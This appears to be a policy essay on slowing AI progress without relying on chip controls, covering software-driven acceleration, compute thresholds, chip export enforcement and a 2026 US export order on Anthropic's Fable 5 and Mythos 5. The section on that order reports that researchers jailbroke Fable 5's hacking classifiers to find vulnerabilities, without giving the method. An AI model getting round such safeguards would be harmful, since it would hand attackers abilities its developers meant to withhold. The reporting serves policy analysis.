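# Policy levers on AI acceleration that do not depend on controlling chips

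## Why chip controls may not be enough when software drives AI progress

Governments that want to influence the pace of artificial intelligence (AI) have mostly worked through computer chips. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips, and of the tools for designing them, to Chinese buyers. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than a set amount of computation, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a similar threshold. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, traces these rules to the assumption that AI systems become more capable mainly through larger-scale training.

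Hardware is easier to regulate because its supply passes through a chokepoint, a stage controlled by a few firms. A small number of plants make virtually all high-end AI chips, as Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window*, and a handful of suppliers provide the memory and the lithography machines. But developers can also build more capable systems with chips they already own by finding better methods, and AI systems now do a growing share of that work. Chip controls could work as intended and still miss much of this progress.

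Besides controlling chips, governments can put export controls on models, require security for models and research secrets, limit researchers' movement, or restrict distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. They can also review research before publication, require labs to report their internal use of AI or get approval for it, hold developers liable for damage, and protect whistleblowers. How much these measures matter depends on how software progress works.

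### What goes into AI progress

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) lists three inputs to AI progress: compute, algorithms and data. Compute means both the hardware for training, running and experimenting on AI systems and the use of that hardware. Algorithms are the methods that turn compute into a working model, and data is what the model learns from. Researchers are a fourth input, because they devise and test the methods. Testing also takes a great deal of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its 2024 research compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments.

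Training produces model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on far less hardware than training took. Barnett writes that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 processors for training, but only a few to run. Research also produces algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished methods, findings or training recipes that let a lab get more capability from the same compute.

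Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by how much compute it takes to reach a fixed level of capability. If the amount halves, efficiency has doubled. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, while algorithmic efficiency has improved roughly two- to sixfold a year. So software has contributed about as much as hardware to AI progress for some time, but AI systems have only recently begun to do some of the research.

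### The software feedback loop

AI R&D automation is the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produces further AI systems. Most of it is internal use, meaning that a developer runs its own model inside the company, whether or not it releases that model. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces better AI systems. The result could be software-driven acceleration, which is faster progress from better algorithms, data and methods without more or better chips.

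Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's hardware could run an AI workforce equivalent to about 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by a factor of ten either way. The hardware can generate on the order of 10^13 tokens (fragments of words) a day. In one benchmark of AI research tasks, models used about 5 × 10^5 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the estimate of 20 million. The calculation assumes no new chips, but it does assume expert-level AI systems that cost no more to run than present ones.

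Speed is the other reason to single out software. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares feedback loops in software, chip design and chip manufacture. A new frontier model takes about three months to train, and smaller improvements after training take less time. A better chip design takes many months to go into production and yield a stock of chips, and a new factory takes years to build.

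### Will the loop speed up or fizzle out?

A growing workforce does not guarantee accelerating progress, because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Whether progress accelerates depends on the returns to research effort, or r, which is the number of times software quality doubles when research effort doubles once. Once AI systems do all the research, better software supplies the extra effort. Each doubling of quality then comes sooner than the last if r is above 1, takes the same time if r is exactly 1, and takes longer if r is below 1.

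The usual model, which Chan and colleagues borrow from the economics of innovation, is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where A is software quality, E is research effort, λ describes how strongly progress responds to extra effort and β how fast new ideas get harder to find. Under full automation E is proportional to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). That rate rises over time only if λ is larger than β, and r is simply λ/β.

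The estimates of r come from a study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of three subfields of AI, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaging across the subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes each doubling take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, in line with recent progress in training efficiency, nine doublings take about 17 months. By the end, progress is more than ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. The calculation starts at full automation and assumes that r stays constant and no other bottleneck appears.

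I would not rely heavily on these numbers because of their problems, most of which Chan and colleagues list themselves.

The 90% intervals around the three estimates are wide, and two of them include values below 1. The data come from years when compute was also growing fast, so some of the gains attributed to research may have come from hardware, which would make the true r lower. But most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, and including them would raise r. Forethought reports a central estimate of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and sees only about even odds that the software loop alone would accelerate.

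### The dispute over compute

The calculation above ignores compute, and chip controls might still slow progress by limiting it. Researchers test ideas by running experiments, and experiments need chips. If millions of automated researchers have to wait for the same hardware, most of them add little to progress.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far labour can substitute for compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline model, the two are substitutes, so a lab with a fixed stock of chips could keep making progress by adding researchers. Their second model assumes that useful experiments must grow along with frontier models. In that model, labour and compute are complements, so a fixed stock of chips holds research back however many researchers there are. The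 same data support both results, and which is right depends on whether small experiments show what will work at large scale. Chan and colleagues see evidence both ways, since researchers already extrapolate from very small runs, but small tests may be a poor guide to models at the frontier.

A second argument is that much measured software progress may come from running a few good ideas on ever more hardware, and would slow if the hardware stopped growing. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM design. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 6.3-fold at 10^15 operations to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. However, the experiments stop at about 10^18 operations, and the argument extrapolates them to 10^23. The argument also fits poorly with the past year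 or so, when capabilities improved without much growth in training compute, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* observes. Better data explains that improvement more easily.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop of AI improving AI software would sustain itself today if hardware and human staff stayed fixed. They multiply three estimates: how much research effort raises algorithmic efficiency, how much AI capability raises research effort, and how much algorithmic efficiency raises capability. If the product is above 1, the acceleration sustains itself. They put the first at about 1 and the third at about 6.5, measuring capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The second must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra index point has to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's models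 gained 16 points from February 2025 to Claude Opus 4.8, and its engineers reported a fourfold speed-up from using Claude. That works out to about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. The fourfold figure is probably too high, so the true value is probably lower, but Cunningham and colleagues also think the return per point is rising.

A large speed-up could still happen if this condition is not met, because in reality neither hardware nor staff is fixed. Formal theory has not settled the matter either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the loop but leaves compute bottlenecks to future work.

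US export controls restrict chip sales to Chinese labs but leave American labs free to buy. If compute is a bottleneck, the controls slow Chinese labs but not an American lab at the frontier.

### A threshold that shrinks

Better algorithms pose a more immediate problem for legal thresholds based on training compute, because developers can reach the same capability while staying under the threshold. Suppose a rule applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in the revoked US order, and some dangerous capability takes exactly that much compute today. If algorithmic progress cuts the requirement threefold a year, the same capability will take about 3.3 × 10^25 operations in a year and 1.1 × 10^25 in two, a ninth of the unchanged threshold. About five weeks later, the requirement will also fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25, though the European Commission can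 also designate a model on other grounds.

The best-known estimate is threefold a year, based on models from 2012 to 2023, and it covers only pre-training, the first and largest phase of training. Other estimates vary widely. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds about 1.6-fold a year with data and model size held fixed. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, guesses tenfold a year for all training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and warns that his guess might change from day to day. The highest estimate, from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), is 16- to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025. The table applies four of these factors to a capability that takes 10^26 operations today.

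| Yearly factor | What it covers | Operations needed after one year | Time for the requirement to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | Fixed data and model size | 6.3 × 10^25 | about 4.9 years |
| 3 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3.3 × 10^25 | about 2.1 years |
| 10 | All training, best guess | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1 year |
| 60 | Catching up with earlier models, upper figure | 1.7 × 10^24 | about 7 months |

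The estimates vary partly because they measure different things and partly because data are thin. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives estimates of 0.1 to 1.6 capability units a year for how fast capability rose with training compute held fixed. Even at the slowest rate in the table, a fixed threshold becomes ineffective within a few years. Regulators can lower the threshold, but each cut extends the rules to more developers and smaller clusters of chips, and Barnett expects compute-based rules to become unworkable if a single consumer processor is ever enough to train the models they target.

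Some capability gains don't increase training compute, so a rule that counts training operations would miss them. *Position: Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes models that perform better when they run for longer on each problem, or when developers connect them to tools and to other models. One small open model matched a larger reasoning model this way.

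### Slowing followers and slowing the leader

The leader is the lab or country with the most capable systems, and a follower is one trying to catch up. A shrinking compute requirement mostly helps followers, who can match last year's best systems with a fraction of the compute. A fixed threshold still covers the leader's biggest training runs, because they keep growing. The feedback loop matters most at the leader, which has the best AI systems for doing research and often the most chips to run them on.

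Export controls on models, security for weights and secrets, and limits on distillation, publication or researchers' movement are mainly meant to stop advances from spreading to followers. Even if they worked perfectly, the leader's own research would continue, and its lead would probably grow. Reporting duties, approval of internal use, liability and whistleblowing can affect that research directly, but a country that slows only its own labs gives foreign followers time to catch up. A government worried about a rival therefore needs different levers from one worried about the speed of AI itself, and the same government may well have both worries.

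### Five tests of enforceability

A policy lever can target the right activity and still fail because nobody can enforce it. Chip controls have this problem too, since some chips are smuggled despite them. Five questions help compare the other levers with chip controls.

1. Is the regulated thing visible? A large data centre is hard to hide, while the weights of the top open models come to about one terabyte, by Barnett's figure, and fit on a portable drive.
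2. How many parties must the authorities watch? A few plants make the advanced chips, but every employee who knows a training recipe can pass it on.
3. Who can detect a breach? When a lab sets a model to work on its own research, most of the evidence stays inside the company, as Chan and colleagues stress.
4. Does the sanction come before or after the harm? A refused export licence stops a shipment before it leaves, whereas a damages claim starts once somebody has suffered a loss.
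5. Can the activity move elsewhere? A chip factory takes years to rebuild abroad, but a researcher can take a job in a country that refuses to cooperate.

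## Chip export controls in practice: H200 licences and the Megaspeed case

Chips suit export control because they are physical goods that officials can count, and because only a few firms can make them or the machines that print their circuits. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, calls one type of these machines, deep-ultraviolet immersion equipment, the most significant chokepoint in making AI chips.

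Even so, China has partly got around the controls. In August 2026 IFP estimated that the US led China 50- to 100-fold in producing AI computing power, but only about tenfold in access to it. The tenfold figure is best treated as a rough estimate, because it relies on work that IFP had not yet published and IFP favours tighter controls.

A fairly small leak could produce a gap of that size. Suppose China makes 1 unit of computing power and the US side makes 50. If 3.6 of the US side's units reach China, China has 4.6 and the US side has 46.4, a ratio of about ten to one. That leak is about 7% of US output but more than three times China's own output. If the US side started with a lead of 100 to 1, a leak of about 8% would produce the same ratio. The calculation leaves out older stocks of chips and sales to other countries.

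IFP blames four leaks: sales that the US government approves, smuggling, foundries that make chips for front companies, and the rental of chips in overseas data centres.

### Approved sales

By default, the US Commerce Department used to refuse licences to sell advanced chips to China. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell approved Chinese customers its H200, a chip one generation behind its Blackwell line. A rule in January 2026 replaced the default refusal with case-by-case review. The conditions included third-party review and limits tied to sales to US customers, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026), and Trump made approval conditional on paying the government a 25% fee.

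The House Foreign Affairs Committee released the licensing records in November 2026. Companies had asked to ship 3.4 million chips between December and May, and Commerce approved 879,868 of them, as Mathur reports in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*. The chips were H200s and a comparable AMD model. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* lists 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, and their chips make up about 31% of the approved total.

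None of the approved chips had shipped as of May, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In July a Commerce official told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few, and Nvidia says it has since stopped them. The H200 licences therefore probably explain little of the gap that IFP described in August, but they show how easily a government can loosen its own controls.

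### Megaspeed and smuggling

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that was spun off from a Chinese gaming business and became a major Nvidia customer. The US Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 after monitoring found signs that chips might be going to China. In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. The same month, agents from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the department's export controls, inspected Megaspeed with Singapore officials. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

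The two departments gave this timeline in a joint statement in November 2026, which Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* summarises. The statement announced no charges against Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing. Singapore's police found no offence, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026), but investigations continue.

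On 23 November 2026 Commerce added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List. Suppliers need a licence to send US technology to a listed company, which Commerce usually refuses. The listing came 17 months after the inspection. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) notes that Commerce had added nobody to the list since October 2025. It acted only after weeks of press coverage and criticism from Congress.

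The criminal case does not explain the delay very well. In *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*, Eastland and Diaz quote BIS justifying the listing by a "significant risk" of diversion, a much lower standard than proof of a crime. Secrecy does not explain the delay well either, because Megaspeed had known about the investigation since the inspection. Commerce says it followed proper procedure.

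It is also unclear how much the listing adds. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, pointed out that Commerce had left out "Footnote 4", which extends a listing to foreign-made goods that depend on US technology. Most Nvidia chips are made in Taiwan, so he expected almost no effect. BIS replied that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now illegal, wherever the chip was made (Gulf News, *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*). Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* largely supports BIS's position, because a separate rule already covers advanced chips worldwide. Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its no-sell list long before, so the listing matters mainly for resellers and other suppliers.

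The total scale of smuggling is harder to estimate. According to the joint statement, 17 defendants in six investigations are accused of smuggling billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors. These allegations cover only the cases that investigators found. According to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, Nvidia's chief executive accepted under oath on 1 December that some chips had been diverted to China, but maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law. Neither the statement nor the testimony gives a number of chips.

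### Front companies and rented chips

A foundry makes chips that other companies design. A front company outside China can order AI chips from a foundry such as TSMC or Samsung and pass them to a Chinese firm. US regulations already limit such orders, but IFP says the government has chosen not to enforce them.

Chinese companies can rent advanced chips abroad instead of smuggling them. In October 2023 BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" with headquarters in China or Macau. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the rule did not state whether this covered a Chinese company renting time on chips in a country such as Malaysia. BIS had also advised that its regulations did not cover the sale of computing capacity, since the provider ships nothing to the user. Chinese labs used this gap. IFP cites a White House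 claim that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3, then the best Chinese model, on advanced Nvidia chips it accessed through cloud services in Thailand.

BIS released an interim rule on 16 November 2026 to close the gap. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will give a company based in China or another restricted country access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The rule also applies to chips already installed abroad. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though US companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt. Foundries face tighter controls and must check who owns their customers. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports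 that operators who already serve restricted companies have 90 days to get a licence.

The limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. It is measured in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so at 16 bits it is 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second. A cluster of that size running at 40% of its peak for 90 days performs about 2.3 × 10^24 operations. That is less than a quarter of the EU's threshold of 10^25 and about a fortieth of the 10^26 in the revoked US order. Chinese companies can therefore still rent enough computing power for experiments and smaller models, but not for the largest training runs. Data centres that share a workload count as one, so a company cannot legally split a big run among several of them. But the limit is fixed, so companies will be able to train more capable models within it as algorithms improve.

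The rule may also be open to legal challenge. As the law firm WilmerHale points out in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had backed a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it believed it needed a change in the law. BIS now says the 2023 rule prohibited such rentals all along, which would mean it left the ban unenforced for three years.

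### The chip bills in Congress

Congress may soon write some of these controls into law. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, House and Senate leaders had agreed by early December 2026 to attach three bills to the annual defence authorization act, and the last committee chairman whose consent they needed had given it. Leaders had not yet released the final text, and both chambers still had to pass it.

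- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and limit Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad. Lau and colleagues describe a November draft that made the ban permanent.
- The Chip Security Act would direct Commerce to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.
- The Match Act would have the US negotiate with allies over chipmaking tools and then apply its own controls to foreign firms. IFP values it mainly for extending the controls on immersion equipment to all of China.

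Nvidia has announced that it will require some overseas cloud customers to use its location-tracking software. This weakens a semiconductor industry group's earlier objection that chip tracking was "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Another objection is that export controls create the competitors they are meant to hold back. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman compares the bills with the satellite export rules of 1998, after which foreign manufacturers built satellites without American parts. He adds that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. But shipments do not measure computing power, and the column gives no way to tell how much of the growth came from export controls rather than China's own efforts to build a chip industry. IFP notes that China's limited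 production still relies on American and allied machines. The satellite comparison is stronger as a warning about the long run, when China may be able to replace those machines.

### The five tests

Chips do well on the five tests while they are in a factory or waiting for an export licence. They do worse after resale, and worse still when the customer only rents them.

| Test | Selling chips | Renting out chips |
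|---|---|---|
| Is it visible? | Yes at the factory, less so after resale | Nothing crosses a border, and an intermediary can hide the real customer |
| How many parties must the authorities watch? | A few designers and foundries, but many resellers | Every large operator of US chips outside the country |
| Who can detect a breach? | BIS, with sellers' records and site inspections | Mainly the operator, who may profit from the breach |
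| When does the sanction come? | Before shipment if BIS refuses a licence, often years later if it investigates a diversion | Before access begins, if the operator applies for a licence |
| Can it move elsewhere? | Factories hardly, resale routes easily | Operators can build in another country, though the new rule applies worldwide |

Some of the failures are inherent to export controls. Once chips are abroad, US agents need foreign cooperation to inspect them, and they may have to trace ownership through several companies. Better tracking and customer checks would help, but determined smugglers will probably still get some chips through.

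Other failures were political choices. The administration approved the H200 licences. By IFP's account it also declined to enforce the foundry rules, and it took 17 months after the inspection to list Megaspeed. In 2025 Nvidia lobbied, with White House backing, to remove from the defence package a bill that would give US buyers priority for AI chips. These events suggest that a control will be fragile if it costs a powerful company a lot of money and depends on officials' discretion, not that chips are hard to control. Rules for AI labs could be fragile for the same reasons.

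### Effects on research at home

Chip controls can slow Chinese labs, although distillation lets those labs recover some of the lost ground. The controls do not limit American labs' research at home, and may speed it up. IFP argues that, while supply is short, every chip sold to China leaves one fewer for American organisations. If compute is the bottleneck in AI research, keeping more chips at home eases that constraint for the leading labs. IFP hopes a longer lead would make it easier for those labs to move compute from automated research to safety work, but export controls do not require them to.

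Chips could still help a government watch domestic research. IFP proposes a registry based on chipmakers' sales records, which would help officials find large clusters but not show what labs run on them. Power use can partly indicate this, since training and running a model draw electricity in different patterns, but it is unclear whether this would work against a lab that tried to disguise its activity. For anything more detailed, officials would have to rely on the labs' own reports. The US government used emergency industrial powers to collect such information in January 2024 and proposed a permanent reporting rule that September, but never finalised it.

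## Export controls on an AI model: the June 2026 order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used the law behind its chip controls to restrict exports of two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic, which makes them, took both offline worldwide within hours. The controls lasted 18 days, and no court ruled on whether they were lawful.

### From release to shutdown and back

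Anthropic released the two models on 9 June. They share an underlying model but differ in their safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners for defending computer systems. Fable 5 went on general release with stronger protections, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. Amazon researchers then found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past these safeguards, and used it to identify several software vulnerabilities.

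Late on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which is quoted in a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard. Anthropic now needed a licence to provide either model abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere, and faced criminal and civil penalties for doing so without one. Lutnick did not explain why. The rules define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order also covered foreign staff in Anthropic's US offices.

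Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore suspended both models for everyone, including Americans. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes. It exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the controls on Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) puts the list at more than 100 US institutions, including government agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, and Fable 5 stayed under the full controls.

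He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these promises or circumstances change. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result "a fragile truce". Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which by its own account blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests.

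### How the order worked in law

Commerce's power comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS, the bureau that also runs the chip controls, applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations, which include a public list of controlled items. Adding an item to the list usually takes time, but BIS can act faster by sending one company a private "is-informed" letter saying that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, with no public notice or comment period. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually to specific buyers.

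The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, identifies the two provisions that Lutnick cited:

- Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.
- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Act lets the government place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

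The deemed-export rule extended the order to foreign persons in the United States. Under the rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person counts as exporting it to that person's home country. For example, giving a controlled chip design to an Indian engineer on a work visa in California counts as an export to India.

### The earlier control on model weights

The government had tried a narrower control on AI models before. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it concerned chips, but it also added model weights to the control list for the first time. Developers would need a licence to send a model's unpublished weights to any other country if training had taken at least 10^26 operations. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) lists 18 destinations, mostly close US allies,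 for which BIS would normally approve a licence, while it would normally refuse one for the rest of the world. The rule also covered weights that foreign developers produced with certain US-controlled chips.

Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* describes the rule's large exemptions. The rule exempted published weights and any closed model less powerful than the most powerful published one. BIS measured power by training operations, so the threshold would have risen whenever somebody published a model trained with more operations than any earlier published model. Publishing one trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, for example, would have exempted every closed model below that figure. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed to train a capable model, so the control would have covered a shrinking share of capable models. When BIS issued the rule, it believed that no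 model met the criteria.

This control would hardly have affected Fable 5's customers, because the weights of a hosted model stay on the developer's servers. It also exempted deemed exports to a company's permanent regular employees. The June 2026 order was therefore much broader.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the Diffusion Rule. Shortly before that date, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to another law firm's summary on Mondaq, so the control on model weights had no practical effect. The Trump administration complained that the rule "would have stifled American innovation". BIS formally rescinded it and took model weights off the control list only in November 2026, in the same rule that restricted remote access to chips, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

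### Is using a model an export?

In the June order, Commerce for the first time treated an AI model as a controlled technology in its own right, apart from its weights or source code, and treated access to the model as an export. The second change matters more, because someone who uses Fable 5 gets answers to prompts but never receives the weights or the code.

BIS had for years taken the opposite view of both cloud software and rented chips. Its advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 did not treat remote use of software as an export if the provider transferred no technology or source code, and Mayer Brown found that the opinions were still on the BIS website after the June order. BIS had also backed a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests that it lacked that power. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026.

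The government could answer that a foreign lab can copy much of a model's ability by distillation, so access gives away some of what the weights contain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers this argument and draws a comparison with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes recover source code from object code with a lot of effort, but the deemed-export rule still excludes object code. BIS has also stated that theoretical or potential access to technology does not count as a release. The comparison with object code is good, but it is weaker if distillation is much easier than reverse engineering.

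Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, offers another theory, that some of Fable 5's answers might themselves be controlled exports. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, which might include working attack code that the model wrote for a foreign user. This theory avoids the dispute about access, since the user clearly receives the answer. But Lutnick's letter named the models, not particular answers, and Anthropic had designed Fable 5 to refuse such requests. Commerce would have to defend the ban as a precaution in case the safeguards failed.

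The order's geographic reach is also hard to defend. The section on military intelligence applies to a short list of countries, but the order covered British and Canadian users as well as Chinese ones. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four House members from both parties asked Lutnick what evidence he had of a military-intelligence risk, and whether Commerce had followed the consultation and public notice process that the Act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology.

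Sanctions law would not obviously have worked better. It already covers some cloud services, as the *Harvard Law Review* essay points out. But Congress has barred its use against "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers.

The government's position is stronger for employees who handle the weights. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest case of controlled technology, and the *Harvard Law Review* essay agrees that giving someone access to them is probably a release. The part of the order closest to AI research therefore had the firmest legal basis.

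Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). The company dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. Because the case ended without settling the question of Commerce's powers, Commerce can try the same legal theory again.

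The November rule on remote access to chips may help it do so. WilmerHale reads that rule as an apparent expansion of BIS's authority. If the rule survives in court, a ban on remote access to models would look less unusual. The comparison is limited, however, because the chip rule still attaches the licence to a physical product, and no product changed hands in Fable 5's case.

### The security case and the charge of disproportion

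David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest public account of the government's reasons. Rozenshtein quotes him as saying that a company both sides trusted had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that officials asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said Anthropic refused, so the government used export controls as a last resort. He claimed the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" usable. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding had led to the order (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

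Anthropic's own statements partly support the government's worry. The company says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 runs on the same underlying model, so its safeguards have to keep those abilities away from the public. Anthropic also accepts that someone will probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Researchers got past some of the safeguards within days of the launch, which gave officials good reason to ask what a better technique might unlock.

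In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the jailbreak used in the demonstration had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all frontier model releases.

Anthropic's post of 30 June said that Fable 5 had in one case written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which its first statement had not mentioned. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same code, including its less capable Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic was testing its own product, so these results deserve some caution. But it also reports that researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily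 strong.

If Anthropic's tests are right, the order denied attackers little that they could not get elsewhere. Commerce reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar hacking abilities, which makes a purely technical explanation for the order harder to accept. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. This added to suspicions that the government was singling the company out, though it doesn't prove that Lutnick acted for that reason.

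Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, presents the case for acting first and settling the technical merits afterwards. That argument is reasonable for a short suspension while engineers examine a possible flaw, but less persuasive for a worldwide ban that lasted more than two weeks, especially if the flaw was as minor as Anthropic's tests suggest. On the public evidence, the government had grounds to demand a quick fix, but the ban looks disproportionately broad.

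### Effects on research inside the lab

Lutnick's order restricted who could use the models and did not mention AI research. It still affected Anthropic's research by accident, because the deemed-export rule covered foreign employees. From 12 to 26 June, they could not legally use the company's strongest models, even to work on its next ones, while American citizens and permanent residents on the same teams could. The order did not limit the experiments Anthropic ran, the chips it used or the autonomy it gave its models.

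A rough calculation suggests that a lab would lose very little work if its foreign staff couldn't use the newest model for two weeks. Suppose 30% of its researchers are foreign persons, and the newest model makes a researcher 20% more productive than the older model that everyone can still use. Both figures are invented for illustration. With full access, the team produces 1.2 units of work a day. When the foreign staff go back to the older model, it produces 0.7 × 1.2 + 0.3 × 1.0 = 1.14 units, a drop of 5%. Over ten working days, the lab loses about half a day's work.

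A strict control on weights could reduce a lab's output far more if foreign researchers had to stop working on the model altogether. In the same example, the lab would lose 30% of its output, or three days' work in two weeks, for as long as the control lasted. Rozenshtein warns that such a control could exclude some of the people needed to fix the problems that worried the government. In the long run, it would also make foreign researchers harder to recruit, the reverse of the problem posed by China's travel limits on its own AI researchers. A government could use such a control to slow its leading lab, but it would be excluding researchers by nationality, which has little to do with how risky their work is.

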